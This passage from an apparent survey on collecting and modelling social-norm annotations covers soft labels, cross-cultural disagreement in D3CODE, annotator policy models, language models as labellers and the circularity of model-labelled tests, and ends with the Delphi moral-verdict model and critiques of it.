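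3. Combine this estimate with an anecdote's own verdicts to get a range of plausible true splits.
4. Calculate what someone who always predicted the true split would score, averaged over that range.

The range can be wide because the median anecdote has only eight verdicts. If every split were equally common, a 3–2 vote would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 22% to 88%, and a 60–40 vote with one from about 50% to 69%. A soft label from five people is therefore only a rough estimate of what the community thinks.

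In simulations designed to resemble the anecdotes, BEST came within 1% of the correct answer. But it assumes that members judge independently. To make this more likely, Lourie and colleagues used only direct replies to the original post, though members can still read earlier replies before writing their own. If some of them adopt the majority view, the forum will look less divided than it is.

The team also made 10,000 dilemmas by pairing short actions from the anecdotes. In one, all five crowd workers thought it was less ethical to ask a family to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. The table shows how well RoBERTa predicted people's answers when trained on different labels. Lower cross-entropy and higher F1 are better. F1 here compares the model's top answer with the majority's.

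| RoBERTa's training labels | Anecdotes: cross-entropy | Anecdotes: F1 | Dilemmas: cross-entropy | Dilemmas: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1.043 | 0.278 | 0.578 | 0.757 |
| Soft labels | 1.027 | 0.346 | 0.570 | 0.764 |
| Each vote as a separate example | 1.045 | 0.239 | 0.570 | 0.763 |
| Vote counts, with Dirichlet output | 1.027 | 0.296 | 0.570 | 0.760 |
| Best possible score (estimate) | 0.735 | 0.682 | 0.495 | 0.848 |

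Soft labels did better than majority votes, but the improvement closed only about 5% of the gap to the best possible cross-entropy on the anecdotes and 10% on the dilemmas. Before scoring, Lourie and colleagues rescaled every model's confidence to fit the data, which probably corrected much of the overconfidence that majority labels cause. A team that skipped this step might gain more from soft labels. Treating each vote as a separate example did worse on the anecdotes, apparently because a few anecdotes have thousands more votes than the rest and dominate the training.

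RoBERTa learned fairly little from the anecdotes with any of these labels. Predicting the forum's overall shares for every anecdote (54% for the other person, 30% for the author and so on) would score roughly 1.13, not much worse than the model's 1.03. RoBERTa did far better on the dilemmas, where its F1 was close to the human score of 0.807. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the anecdotes are hard mainly because the stories are complicated, rather than because the model lacks basic ethical judgement.

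### Splits over where to draw the line

A soft label shows how many people disagree but not how far apart their norms are. Suppose a guest arrives 15 minutes late for dinner. One host thinks lateness becomes rude after 14 minutes and another thinks it does after 16. They give opposite verdicts on this guest, although their norms are almost identical.

May, Flek and Welch (2024), in *A Perspectivist Corpus of Numbers in Social Judgements*, collected labels that can show this. They took situations containing numbers from the Commonsense Norm Bank and asked annotators to replace each number with the range of values for which they thought the verdict held. They kept each annotator's range separate and recorded the annotators' demographic details.

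One such question can replace many verdicts. If five people think lateness becomes rude after 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 minutes, then two of them (40%) would call a guest rude at 12 minutes and four (80%) at 25. The team can calculate a soft label for every possible delay from these answers. This only works for norms that depend on a quantity, such as a delay, a price or a distance, so it wouldn't help much with jumping the queue.

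### What predicted disagreement in 21 countries

Scruples records only vote totals, so it can't show whether the people who blame an author differ from those who excuse her. For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries how offensive they found English social media comments. Each participant rated 40 comments on a five-point scale, then answered a questionnaire about six moral values: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding people according to merit), authority, loyalty and purity.

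D3CODE grouped its countries into eight regions, and at least three people from each region rated every comment. It has at least 100 participants in all but two countries, whereas VideoNorms had three annotators per country, so one person's habits are much less likely to be mistaken for a national difference in D3CODE.

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) analysed the variation in these participants' ratings. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of it, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. The rest presumably comes from the comments themselves and from people's reactions to particular comments.

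Average ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. On a scale starting at 0, the average rating was 1.19 in the Arab countries but 0.80 in Oceania and the Sinosphere (China and culturally related countries). These gaps are small compared with the variation within each of these regions, where the standard deviation was between 1.2 and 1.5. Half of the participants received a definition of "extremely offensive", which reduced the regional differences but did not remove them.

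Moral values also weakly predicted the ratings. Participants who scored one point above their country's average for care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the figure for purity was 0.05. A country's average level of care had no significant effect, which Davani and colleagues take as a sign that individual values matter more. But the estimated effect of the country average was larger (0.27), and with only 21 countries, it is too imprecise to show which matters more. The 39.5% also includes anything consistent about a person, such as a habit of avoiding the top of the scale, so much of it may have nothing to do with values.

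D3CODE also compared people grouped by region with people grouped by their answers to the values questionnaire. Those who cared little about purity but moderately about everything else agreed with each other 1.46 times as much as with outsiders, the highest ratio of any group. People who scored low on most values agreed with each other less than with outsiders, with a ratio of 0.75. The ratios for regions ranged from 1.00 to 1.36. Even the most cohesive group had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.18, so a shared region or set of values leaves most disagreement unexplained.

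*P1SCO* (2026) found similar patterns in more than 28,000 annotations of social interactions online, where gender, age, politics, nationality and personality all significantly predicted people's labels. With that much data, though, an effect can be statistically significant but too small to predict how one person will label an interaction.

Annotators also disagreed more about comments that mentioned social groups, such as Muslims or transgender people, than about other comments, even though the team had picked most of the others because they were likely to be contentious. One comment asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most annotators found it offensive in four regions, including North America and the Arab countries, and inoffensive in the other four, including Western Europe and Sub-Saharan Africa.

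Davani and colleagues use examples like this to show that the choice of region can change the final labels. The averages over thousands of comments are much better evidence of regional differences. In a single example, a region's majority may be two people out of three, and an even split between eight regions is the most likely result even if everyone answers at random.

### Predicting one person's verdict

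Since country explains so little, looking at what annotators write about themselves might help. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (Henderson, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tried this on r/AmItheAsshole. *Unifying Data Perspectivism and Personalization* (2022) had already treated the forum's members as annotators and found that how well this worked varied with the relationship between the people in the story.

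Henderson and colleagues had 212,000 verdicts from 13,000 members, along with 3.6 million other comments by the same people. They sorted comments containing personal information into four types:

- demographics, such as being 22 years old
- experiences, such as working as a civil engineer
- attitudes, such as a view on computers in exams
- relationships, such as tension with a sister

The model predicted best when it drew on the larger pool of comments without filtering them by type of disclosure. A more varied mix of disclosures didn't help. However, sorting errors could have hidden real differences between the types. When the team checked 100 comments of each type, between 9 and 25 weren't clean self-disclosures.

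Choosing relevant comments did help. The model predicted a member's verdict on a new post correctly 71.4% of the time when given five of her comments that resembled the post, compared with 67.1% when given five random ones. With 30 similar comments, accuracy was only 68.8%. The comments came from the same forum, so a similar one may well contain her opinion of a comparable case. If so, the model was predicting her verdict mainly from her earlier judgements.

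About 70% of the verdicts were that the author wasn't at fault, so always predicting this would be almost as accurate as the model. The model's F1 of 62.6 out of 100 suggests that it learned more than the most common answer, but it was still far from reliably predicting individuals' verdicts.

### Whose answers language models match

Language models also come closer to some people's answers than to others'. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models on 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry 101. Fifty people had labelled each rule, and Forbes supplied their age, gender, income and other details. Each model chose one of the dataset's five bands to estimate how many people would agree with a rule. The team measured how many bands separated a model's answer from the most common answer in each demographic group.

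All 11 models came closest to people under 40, people who had never married and people without children. Because young adults are less likely to have married or had children, these three results may have a single cause. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and the other three to those earning under $30,000. Six came closest to women and five to men. Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that the models align with younger, wealthier adults, but their results support this better for age than for wealth.

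The question asked how many people would agree with a rule, so a close match shows only that a model estimates public opinion as young people do. The model and the young people might still approve of different things.

People's answers also matched slightly less often than expected by chance, with a chance-corrected agreement of −0.03. When answers vary this much, a few people can change a group's most common answer, especially if the group is small. Models may therefore have seemed closest to some groups partly because those groups were larger and gave steadier results. The inconsistency may also explain why GPT-2 couldn't learn to predict agreement from Social Chemistry's labels.

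Prompt wording could matter a great deal. Llama-3.1-8B was about 0.8 bands away from the most common human answer when the prompt gave only the options, but about 2.5 bands away when it also described each one. All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may match different groups.

### Mistakes, unclear guidelines and differing values

The same 60/40 split can have different causes. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three, each with its own remedy. The table applies them to the bakery clips.

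| Cause of disagreement | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake | An annotator judges the wrong customer | Better training and quality checks |
| Unclear guideline | Nobody has said whether rejoining a friend counts as jumping the queue | A clearer guideline |
| Differing values | Some annotators think a parent with a crying baby may go first | A decision about whose view to use, or labels that keep both |

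Majority voting treats all three alike. Oesterling and colleagues add that unclear guidelines and differing values can be hard to separate, because clarifying a rule often means taking a side. If the team adds a rule that parents must wait like everyone else, annotators will agree more, but only because the team has settled the dispute for them.

Attempts to remove mistakes can also remove unusual opinions. Scruples screened the workers who labelled its dilemmas with a program that scores people's reliability by how much they agree with others. This excludes careless workers, but it may also exclude careful ones with uncommon values. D3CODE used a fairer check. Participants had to recognise five plainly harmless comments, so someone with unusual views on contested comments could still pass.

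Even so, some D3CODE participants may have misunderstood comments. Participants in North America, Western Europe and Oceania said they didn't understand a comment about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. People in mostly English-speaking countries probably don't understand English comments less well than others do. Participants elsewhere may have guessed more often instead of saying they were confused, and those guesses could explain some of the regional differences.

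Agreement figures don't show why annotators disagree. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), two returning annotators found stigma in 30% and 25% of items, while a new annotator found it in 67%. She may have misunderstood the guidelines, she may have had a lower threshold for what counts as stigma, or the other two may have developed a shared interpretation that wasn't in the guidelines. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion. Their chance-corrected agreement ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 under the same guidelines, depending mainly on who was annotating.

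### Annotator Policy Models

Oesterling and colleagues try to identify the causes by working out each annotator's own rules from her labels. They do this with what they call Annotator Policy Models, built as follows:

1. A language model lists concepts that bear on whether a text is safe, such as ammunition. One dataset produced 483.
2. Software marks which concepts each text contains.
3. For each annotator, a simple model learns which concepts, or combinations of them, lead her to answer "unsafe".
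4. The team compares the resulting rules between annotators, or with rules learned from experts' labels.

The concepts are meant to be purely factual, such as whether a text mentions a weapon. The facts are therefore the same for every annotator, and the models differ only in the verdicts people base on those facts. The dress-code experiment also separated factual labels from judgements of violation, but here software supplies the facts.

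To test the method, the team instructed GPT-4o to label texts as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. The models recovered this difference, since Alice's rules relied on drugs and left out weapons, while Bob's did the reverse. When five language models acted as annotators, the rules predicted their labels with 71% to 83% accuracy, somewhat short of the "more than 80%" in the abstract. On one of the two datasets, models built from combinations of concepts missed 38% to 52% of the texts that the annotator had labelled unsafe.

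The team then applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. Some annotators marked a conversation unsafe when the user said something harmful, even if the chatbot responded safely. Oesterling and colleagues classify this as a mistake, because the task was to judge only the response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The team attributes these objections to unclear guidelines.

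Oesterling and colleagues also compared demographic groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied kindly and then talked about Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older annotators to find this unsafe, which the researchers present as a difference in values.

So when individuals object to a chatbot changing the subject, the researchers attribute this to unclear guidelines, but when a generation objects, they attribute it to values. The models show which features go with an "unsafe" label, but researchers still have to decide why. Clarifying the instructions and collecting new labels would help. If a pattern then disappeared, it probably came from a mistake or an unclear guideline, whereas a persistent pattern would more likely reflect values. This test isn't conclusive, because people can follow a rule they disagree with.

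The rules also let a concept make a text less safe but never safer, which makes exceptions awkward to express. For example, an annotator may accept a slur when a teacher quotes it. The model can't learn that quoting it excuses a slur, so it needs a separate rule for slurs used as insults.

Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the rules of underrepresented groups to those learned from the majority, so that the system flags anything a group considers harmful. This would preserve objections that majority voting discards. But it would give each group a veto, and it would not help a group that accepts something the majority condemns.

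### Labelling alone or after discussion

Annotators can also explain their reasons to each other. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) hired two small groups in the United States to label 11,973 comments from news sites for qualities such as curiosity and moral outrage. The annotators helped revise the definitions during three training sessions, then met weekly for ten weeks to discuss difficult examples. The table compares their agreement with that of crowd workers who labelled similar data alone. It uses Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance.

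| Quality | Labelling alone | With discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Constructiveness | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Curiosity | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Empathy | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Alienation | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Moral outrage | 0.30 | 0.53 |

Agreement was 0.248 higher on average with discussion, but the team had also interviewed these annotators, trained them and employed them for weeks. Better definitions can also raise agreement without discussion. In two pilot studies with crowd workers, alpha ranged from 0.09 to 0.25 with the original definitions and from 0.12 to 0.43 with the revised ones.

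Discussion probably clarifies the task. Many of the comments concerned Canadian politics, which several annotators knew little about, while another annotator could explain references to Hawaii and Japan. Sharing knowledge like this corrects mistakes without changing anyone's values. Weeks after they started, the annotators also found new problems with the definitions that people who label alone for an hour would probably miss. Jurgens and colleagues also learned through discussion that they had read some messages differently.

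But discussion can also make people conform. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues showed annotators their results each week and raised the pay of one group that worked quickly and agreed well, which may have encouraged people to agree. None of the annotators placed themselves at or to the right of the political centre, although many of the comments were political. They may have reached a shared interpretation easily because nobody was there to argue for a different one. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge this lack of diversity and note that alpha measures how well annotators agree rather than the quality of their labels.

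Some annotators seem to hold back in front of others. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators looked for sentences that demean disabled people. They felt less confident calling a sentence "not ableist" in a group and chose "unrelated" instead. People can also overestimate how much a group agrees. Most students in *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) said their group had reached consensus, but the average Fleiss' kappa was only 0.62.

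A team could check for conformity by having everyone label the cases privately before and after the discussion. It could also have two groups discuss the same cases separately. The groups should move towards the same answers if discussion clarifies the question, but are likely to settle on different ones if people mostly follow whoever speaks first. Groups with similar backgrounds could still arrive at the same bias, so the comparison would work best between groups that differ in age or politics.

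## When a language model supplies the labels

Training annotators and letting them discuss difficult cases takes weeks, while a language model can label thousands of items in an afternoon. The model has also been trained on much of what people have written about norms. Many of the projects described so far used models to propose norms, write dialogues or score answers. How much a team can use a model in place of human annotators depends on which labels it needs.

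### Predicting the average rating

The best evidence in favour of models comes from *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, a 2025 study by Pontus Strimling, Kimmo Eriksson and colleagues. They combined 37 behaviours, such as laughing and reading, with 15 situations, such as a church and a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. They recruited 555 people in the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). Models estimated the average rating for every scenario. The table shows how far their estimates were from the true averages, and how many of the people were further away.

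| Model | Average error (points) | People it outperformed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The comparison favours the models, because they predicted the average rating while people gave their own. Someone who rates kissing in a cinema at 8 is more than three points above the average of 4.6, but she may know that other people mind. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is mostly a person's estimate of the shared standard.

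The same group's 2026 follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms*, removed this difference by asking 320 people to estimate the average. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if each act were either right or wrong.

### Why one person is easy to beat

The standard errors in the 2025 study imply that people's ratings of a typical scenario have a standard deviation of about two points. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, one person's rating is typically about 1.6 points from the average. The mean of several people's ratings is much closer, because high and low ratings offset each other. By this rough calculation, the mean of six or seven people's ratings would be about as close as GPT-4.5's rating.

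Adding more models helps less because they make similar mistakes. All four overestimated the acceptability of kissing in a cinema and underestimated that of mumbling there, although mumbling may be the most considerate way to talk during a film. Three of the four rated reading in church much too low. Their ratings may fit reading a novel, while people thought of hymns and scripture.

Between pairs of models, the correlation of these errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of about 0.5. If every model has the same typical error and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging k of them leaves this share of the error:

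√(ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

| Estimates averaged | Error left if mistakes are independent | Error left if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 79% |
| 16 | 25% | 73% |
| No limit | 0% | 71% |

The follow-up study found this pattern in practice. Averaging improved people's estimates greatly but the models' estimates very little, and combinations of people and models did best. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), which tested responses to news headlines, found that simply averaging several models could make a shared bias worse.

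People can share mistakes too, when asked what others think. Averaging the 1972 landlords' guesses about each other would have given the mistaken estimate that half of them would turn away unmarried couples.

A model can also learn to predict the average rating of a scenario without being able to notice the details that would make a particular case unusual. Each scenario consists only of a behaviour and a place, such as drinking water at a job interview, with no information about the people involved or any history.

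### Ninety societies

The 2025 averages came from one country. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 scenarios. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling then asked four models to estimate each society's average rating.

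| Model | Differences between societies (survey = 1) | Correlation with the survey's pattern | Consistency of repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

The models understated the differences between societies by more than half. They were also poor at identifying which societies are stricter about a given behaviour. The best of the four correlations was 0.33, which means that model's estimates account for only about 11% of the variation between societies. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raises the best correlation only to 0.40.

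A test within one society can hide this weakness. Laughing is fine at a party and out of place at a funeral almost everywhere, so a model that gives nearly the same ratings for every society will still get most scenarios roughly right.

The last column shows whether a model ranks societies the same way when asked again. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent and had the lowest correlation with the survey. So a team that runs a model five times and gets consistent labels has learned very little about whether they are correct.

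The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking and reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about how cultures differ on conduct they find vulgar. The survey covered only 15 behaviours, so this is still a guess, but it fits the earlier point that most norms go unspoken.

Prompting in the local language raised the correlations modestly, by 0.04 to 0.12, in a smaller test. However, none of the models recovered the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire. When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States was second closest. Labels from a prompt that doesn't mention a place will therefore probably reflect the model's estimates for the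 United States.

The survey's samples weren't representative, and about 70% of respondents were students. This probably isn't the main problem, because asking GPT-5 specifically about students raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30. The results don't show whether the models lack information about other societies or have it but don't use it when producing a number.

### Which mug?

Someone in a shared kitchen asks for a mug when there are three nearby, one clean and two with leftover coffee. She means the clean one if she wants a drink, or a dirty one if she is washing up. The listener can't tell which from her words alone, and has to work out which norm applies.

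In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) built a test called SNIC (Situated Norms in Context) from requests like this. They wrote 120 scenes, each with a task, five to seven objects and an ambiguous request. Seven of the test's nine categories each rely on a single norm, such as serving with clean dishes or not cleaning something that is in use. The other two put norms in conflict. In one, a hazard such as broken glass should take priority over dirty dishes.

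To check their expected answers, they asked 210 people to read six scenes each and mark every object the speaker might mean. The team kept the 51 scenes in which the expected object got the most votes, including ties. Agreement was modest even in these scenes. Of all the answers, 50% included only the expected object, 34% included it along with others, and 16% left it out. Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.11 to 0.22, depending on the category.

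A program then turned the 51 scenes into 9,000 by changing the objects and settings while keeping properties such as "clean" and "dirty". Nobody independently checked the generated scenes, and their answers are correct only if the original norm still holds after the change. The 9,000 scenes also cover only nine categories. Llama-3 3B, a small model, scored 67% on the original scenes but 34% on the generated ones. Abrams and colleagues attribute the generally lower scores to harder distractors, but the new objects and settings may also have changed something that mattered to the answer.

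| Model | Correct from the description alone | Correct with the norms listed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 94% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 45% | 80% |
| Llama-3 3B | 34% | 27% |
| Average of all 12 models | 45% | 71% |

In the last column, the models also had a formal, code-like description of the scene, but adding this alone made little difference on average. Abrams and colleagues conclude that models can follow these norms when told them but don't reliably infer them. They report particular trouble with norms that were implicit, underspecified or in conflict. Models that did well at choosing clean cooking tools tended to do badly when they had to deal with a hazard before dirty dishes.

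The models did much better with the norms listed, but this doesn't prove that they hadn't learned the norms. The list contains the rules used to write the answers, including which norm takes priority in a conflict. People might also have agreed much more if they had seen the list, but nobody tested this. They agreed least on the two conflict categories, where only 31% and 37% of answers contained just the expected object. In such cases, a model's choice of something else may be reasonable. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

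Still, SNIC shows that scoring well on average ratings doesn't guarantee that a model will hand over the right mug. A model can correctly predict that people prefer clean mugs but fail to apply this to the request.

### Confidence under the wrong definition

A team might hope to catch bad labels by asking the model how sure it is and sending uncertain cases to people. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested this at Caltech in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, using nine older models and five datasets of toxic or hateful posts, each with its own definition of what counts. For example, an insult to a fellow gamer may count as toxic in a gaming dataset but not as hate speech, which usually means an attack on a group. They gave models either the right definition or one written for a different dataset.

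| Definition given to the model | Accuracy | Posts flagged, compared with the right definition | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own | 82.0% | – | 88.1% |
| Hate speech (Fox News comments) | 82.6% | 7 points fewer | 90.6% |
| Hate speech (Twitter) | 78.5% | 12 points fewer | 88.1% |
| General toxicity | 81.1% | 9 points more | 85.0% |
| Gaming toxicity | 76.4% | 13 points more | 88.5% |

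The models flagged fewer posts under narrow definitions and more under broad ones, but their confidence hardly changed. It reflected the estimated likelihood that a post fitted the given definition, and did not indicate when that definition was wrong for the task. One wrong definition led to slightly higher accuracy than the right ones, so a mismatch isn't always harmful.

A person given the wrong guidelines might be just as confident, but the study didn't test this. Human annotators can, however, object to a guideline. Annotators who met weekly to discuss news comments found new problems with their definitions, while a model asked only for a label and a percentage can't report such problems.

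When a model mislabelled a post without being given a definition or examples, adding instructions or examples corrected the label only 34.8% of the time. This figure probably includes some prompts with wrong definitions, because the underlying counts imply eight prompts per mistake and only five used correct definitions or examples. It may therefore understate what a good prompt can do. Corrections were rarest (20.8%) where the model had been more than 90% confident. Sending people only the cases where the model is uncertain would therefore miss the mistakes that prompting is least able to fix.

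Casanova and colleagues recommend asking the model, before labelling begins, to explain the concept in its own words, then comparing its answer with the definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. For the bakery clips, a team could ask a model what counts as jumping the queue and check whether its answer covers numbered tickets. The study covered toxicity and, more briefly, irony and subjectivity, so the method may not work for social norms.

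### Which labels still need people

Models are most useful for factual labels, such as whether a post mentions a weapon, and for rough average ratings of familiar behaviour in a society that people write about a lot. They can also draft norms for people to correct, though the VideoNorms annotators changed many of Gemini's drafts, especially for the Chinese clips. People still need to check a sample of each kind of output.

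People need to supply the labels when a team wants to know how societies differ or how opinion within a group is split. A model asked the same question 20 times will mostly repeat the same view, so its answers can't replace those of 20 people. People also need to decide which norm should come first when norms conflict. A model can suggest an order, but the people in SNIC disagreed so much that any single order needs support from the group concerned.

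New and changing norms also need fresh labels. Everyday norms have become more permissive over time, so a model may repeat a standard from older text. Norms about machines are newer still. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) used Krupka and Weber's method to measure how appropriate people consider various divisions of money in the dictator game. People rated the divisions as less appropriate overall when a language model made them than when a person did, but they rated the same division as most appropriate in both cases. A model trained only on people's judgements of each other would miss this difference.

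Teams often save money by having people check only the items on which several models disagree, but this misses mistakes the models share. For example, the four models in the 2025 study gave similar ratings to mumbling in a cinema, so nobody would have checked those ratings. People should also check a random sample of the items on which the models agree.

### When similar models write and take the test

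Shared mistakes are most harmful when a team uses one model's labels to test others. Suppose a model labels 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 15 wrong, and the team uses those labels to test two other models. One resembles the labelling model and makes many of the same mistakes, while the other is more accurate but makes different ones.

| Model tested | Cases it really gets wrong | Mistakes shared with the labelling model | True accuracy | Score on the test |
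|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar model | 15 | 12 | 85% | 94% |
| Different model | 10 | 2 | 90% | 79% |

When a label is wrong, a model that resembles the labelling model and shares its mistake gains a point, while a better model that answers correctly loses one. The test is circular because it counts agreement with the labelling model as knowledge of the norm. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova et al., 2026) gives the same warning about benchmarks that use one model to judge another.

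The ratings for reading in church show how this could happen. People rated it 6.4 out of 9 on average, while GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7 and Claude Sonnet 4 estimated 2.4. If GPT-4.5 had supplied the answers, Claude would have scored well on this item, and a model that matched the human average would have failed it. The hidden-norm group chats carry a similar risk, because one Gemini model labelled the transcripts and another was among the models tested. Those labels alone can't show whether resembling the labeller raised the tested Gemini model's score.

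Using a labelling model from another company only reduces the problem, because the errors in the 2025 study were correlated across three companies' models. The same circularity can affect training when developers use one model's judgements as the reward for another.

A team that can get only a few human labels should use them for the test set. Faulty training labels from a model can teach the system mistakes, and if a similar model labels the test set, those mistakes can be scored as correct. Human test labels can reveal them. The test set doesn't have to be large. With 400 randomly chosen cases, a measured accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points.

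## From labels to behaviour: Delphi, story-trained agents and assistants

A model that recognises a norm doesn't necessarily follow it. It can classify jumping a queue as rude and still advise a user to walk to the front. Developers have tried to connect labels with behaviour by training a model to give verdicts on request, by using such verdicts to limit what another system does, and by training an assistant on the labels directly.

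### Delphi, a model that gives verdicts

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, trained a language model called Delphi to predict how people would judge a situation described in a few words. Delphi rates ignoring a friend's phone call as rude, but okay during working hours. It also rates mowing the lawn late at night as rude, unless you live in the middle of nowhere. Each answer has a class (good, discretionary or bad) and a short verdict in words.

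The team built the training data, called the Commonsense Norm Bank, by converting five existing datasets into a common format.

| Source | What the examples contain | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry 101 | Actions to judge | 971,620 |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Rules to agree or disagree with | 477,514 |
| Moral Stories | Actions to judge | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions to compare | 28,296 |
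| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts, some of them offensive | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short everyday scenarios with clear answers | 20,948 |

The 1.7 million examples far outnumber the judgements people made, because the same action appears in several forms. Each of the 24,000 actions in Moral Stories appears six times, as a statement and as a question with each of three amounts of context. Actions from Social Chemistry appear in four forms. About 87% of the examples come from Social Chemistry, so its 137 workers wrote most of the rules that Delphi learned.

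The conversion also dropped Social Chemistry's estimates of how many people agree with each rule, which aren't among the training fields that Jiang and colleagues list. Delphi could therefore learn a rule that few people accept as if it were widely accepted.

The table compares Delphi's accuracy with that of GPT-3, a general language model from 2020, and with always giving the most common answer.

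| Test | Delphi | GPT-3 with 30 examples | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the action good, discretionary or bad? | 80.4% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| Is it bad or not? | 93.5% | 68.9% | 66.1% |
| Is this rule right? | 98.0% | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Do people find the written verdict on an action plausible? | 91.2% | 83.9% | – |

The 98.0% is less impressive than it looks because many of the wrong rules are easy to reject. The team created them by automatically reversing the judgement in real rules, which produces sentences such as "it is rude to protect the feelings of others".

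Jiang and colleagues also give overall figures of 92.8% for Delphi and 60.2% for GPT-3, but these seem to measure different things. Delphi's figure matches the average share of its written verdicts that people found plausible. GPT-3's matches its average score at choosing between fixed classes with no examples in its prompt. With 30 examples, GPT-3 reached 82.8% on the plausibility measure. Delphi was still clearly better on that measure, but its lead was 10 points, compared with the 33-point gap between the overall figures.

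The team also tested which training examples matter by training a smaller version of Delphi only on simple situations such as "ignoring", which made up about 7% of the data. Another copy, trained on a random 1% of the data that included detailed situations, did better. This supports NormBank's approach of collecting contrasting cases, although the team identified simple situations only by the absence of words such as "if", "while" and "from".

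### Where Delphi failed

Delphi often changed its answer for details that shouldn't matter. It called practising the drums okay at 12:00 and 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It said killing a bear or a cute bear was wrong, but its answer changed for an ugly bear. Pleasant wording could also override an obvious verdict. Delphi answered that genocide was okay "if it creates jobs" and that torturing a cat was okay "if others don't see it".

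Delphi's accuracy on the norms of other cultures was uneven. It correctly distinguished greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek in France from doing so in Vietnam, but wrongly labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal.

To test Delphi for social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, producing statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of all the statements, and with 6.1% of those about groups defined by wealth or social class. When they changed "have" to "should have", the overall figure fell to 0.2%. They conclude that Delphi had learned to distinguish how the world is from how it ought to be.

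The test can't establish this, because the correct answer was always to agree. A model that accepted any sentence containing "should have the right" would make no mistakes. Including rights that nobody should have, such as a landlord's right to read a tenant's letters, would have ruled out that possibility.

The team then took 78,131 queries from Delphi's public demo, many of them about race, gender and other identities, and asked people to correct its answers. Training on the corrections reduced disagreement with the original statements from 1.3% to 0.7%, without affecting accuracy on the Norm Bank. Users had exposed weaknesses that the original datasets missed. But the annotators saw Delphi's answer before giving their own, so they may have been anchored in the same way as the VideoNorms annotators.

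### Is a verdict only a description?

Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a descriptive model, meaning that it predicts what people think, whether or not those people are right. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) argue in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that a model can't be descriptive if it issues moral verdicts. A moral judgement tells people how they ought to act, so a system that produces one for any situation typed into it is prescribing behaviour, whatever its makers intend.

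They also see a conflict between this output and the team's aim of collecting diverse opinions. A description of what people think should include their disagreements, but prescriptions that did so would contradict each other. In their view, averaging the opinions doesn't solve this, because ethics develops through debate and dissent, and an average only captures opinion at one moment. They add that nobody can hold a model responsible for its judgements.

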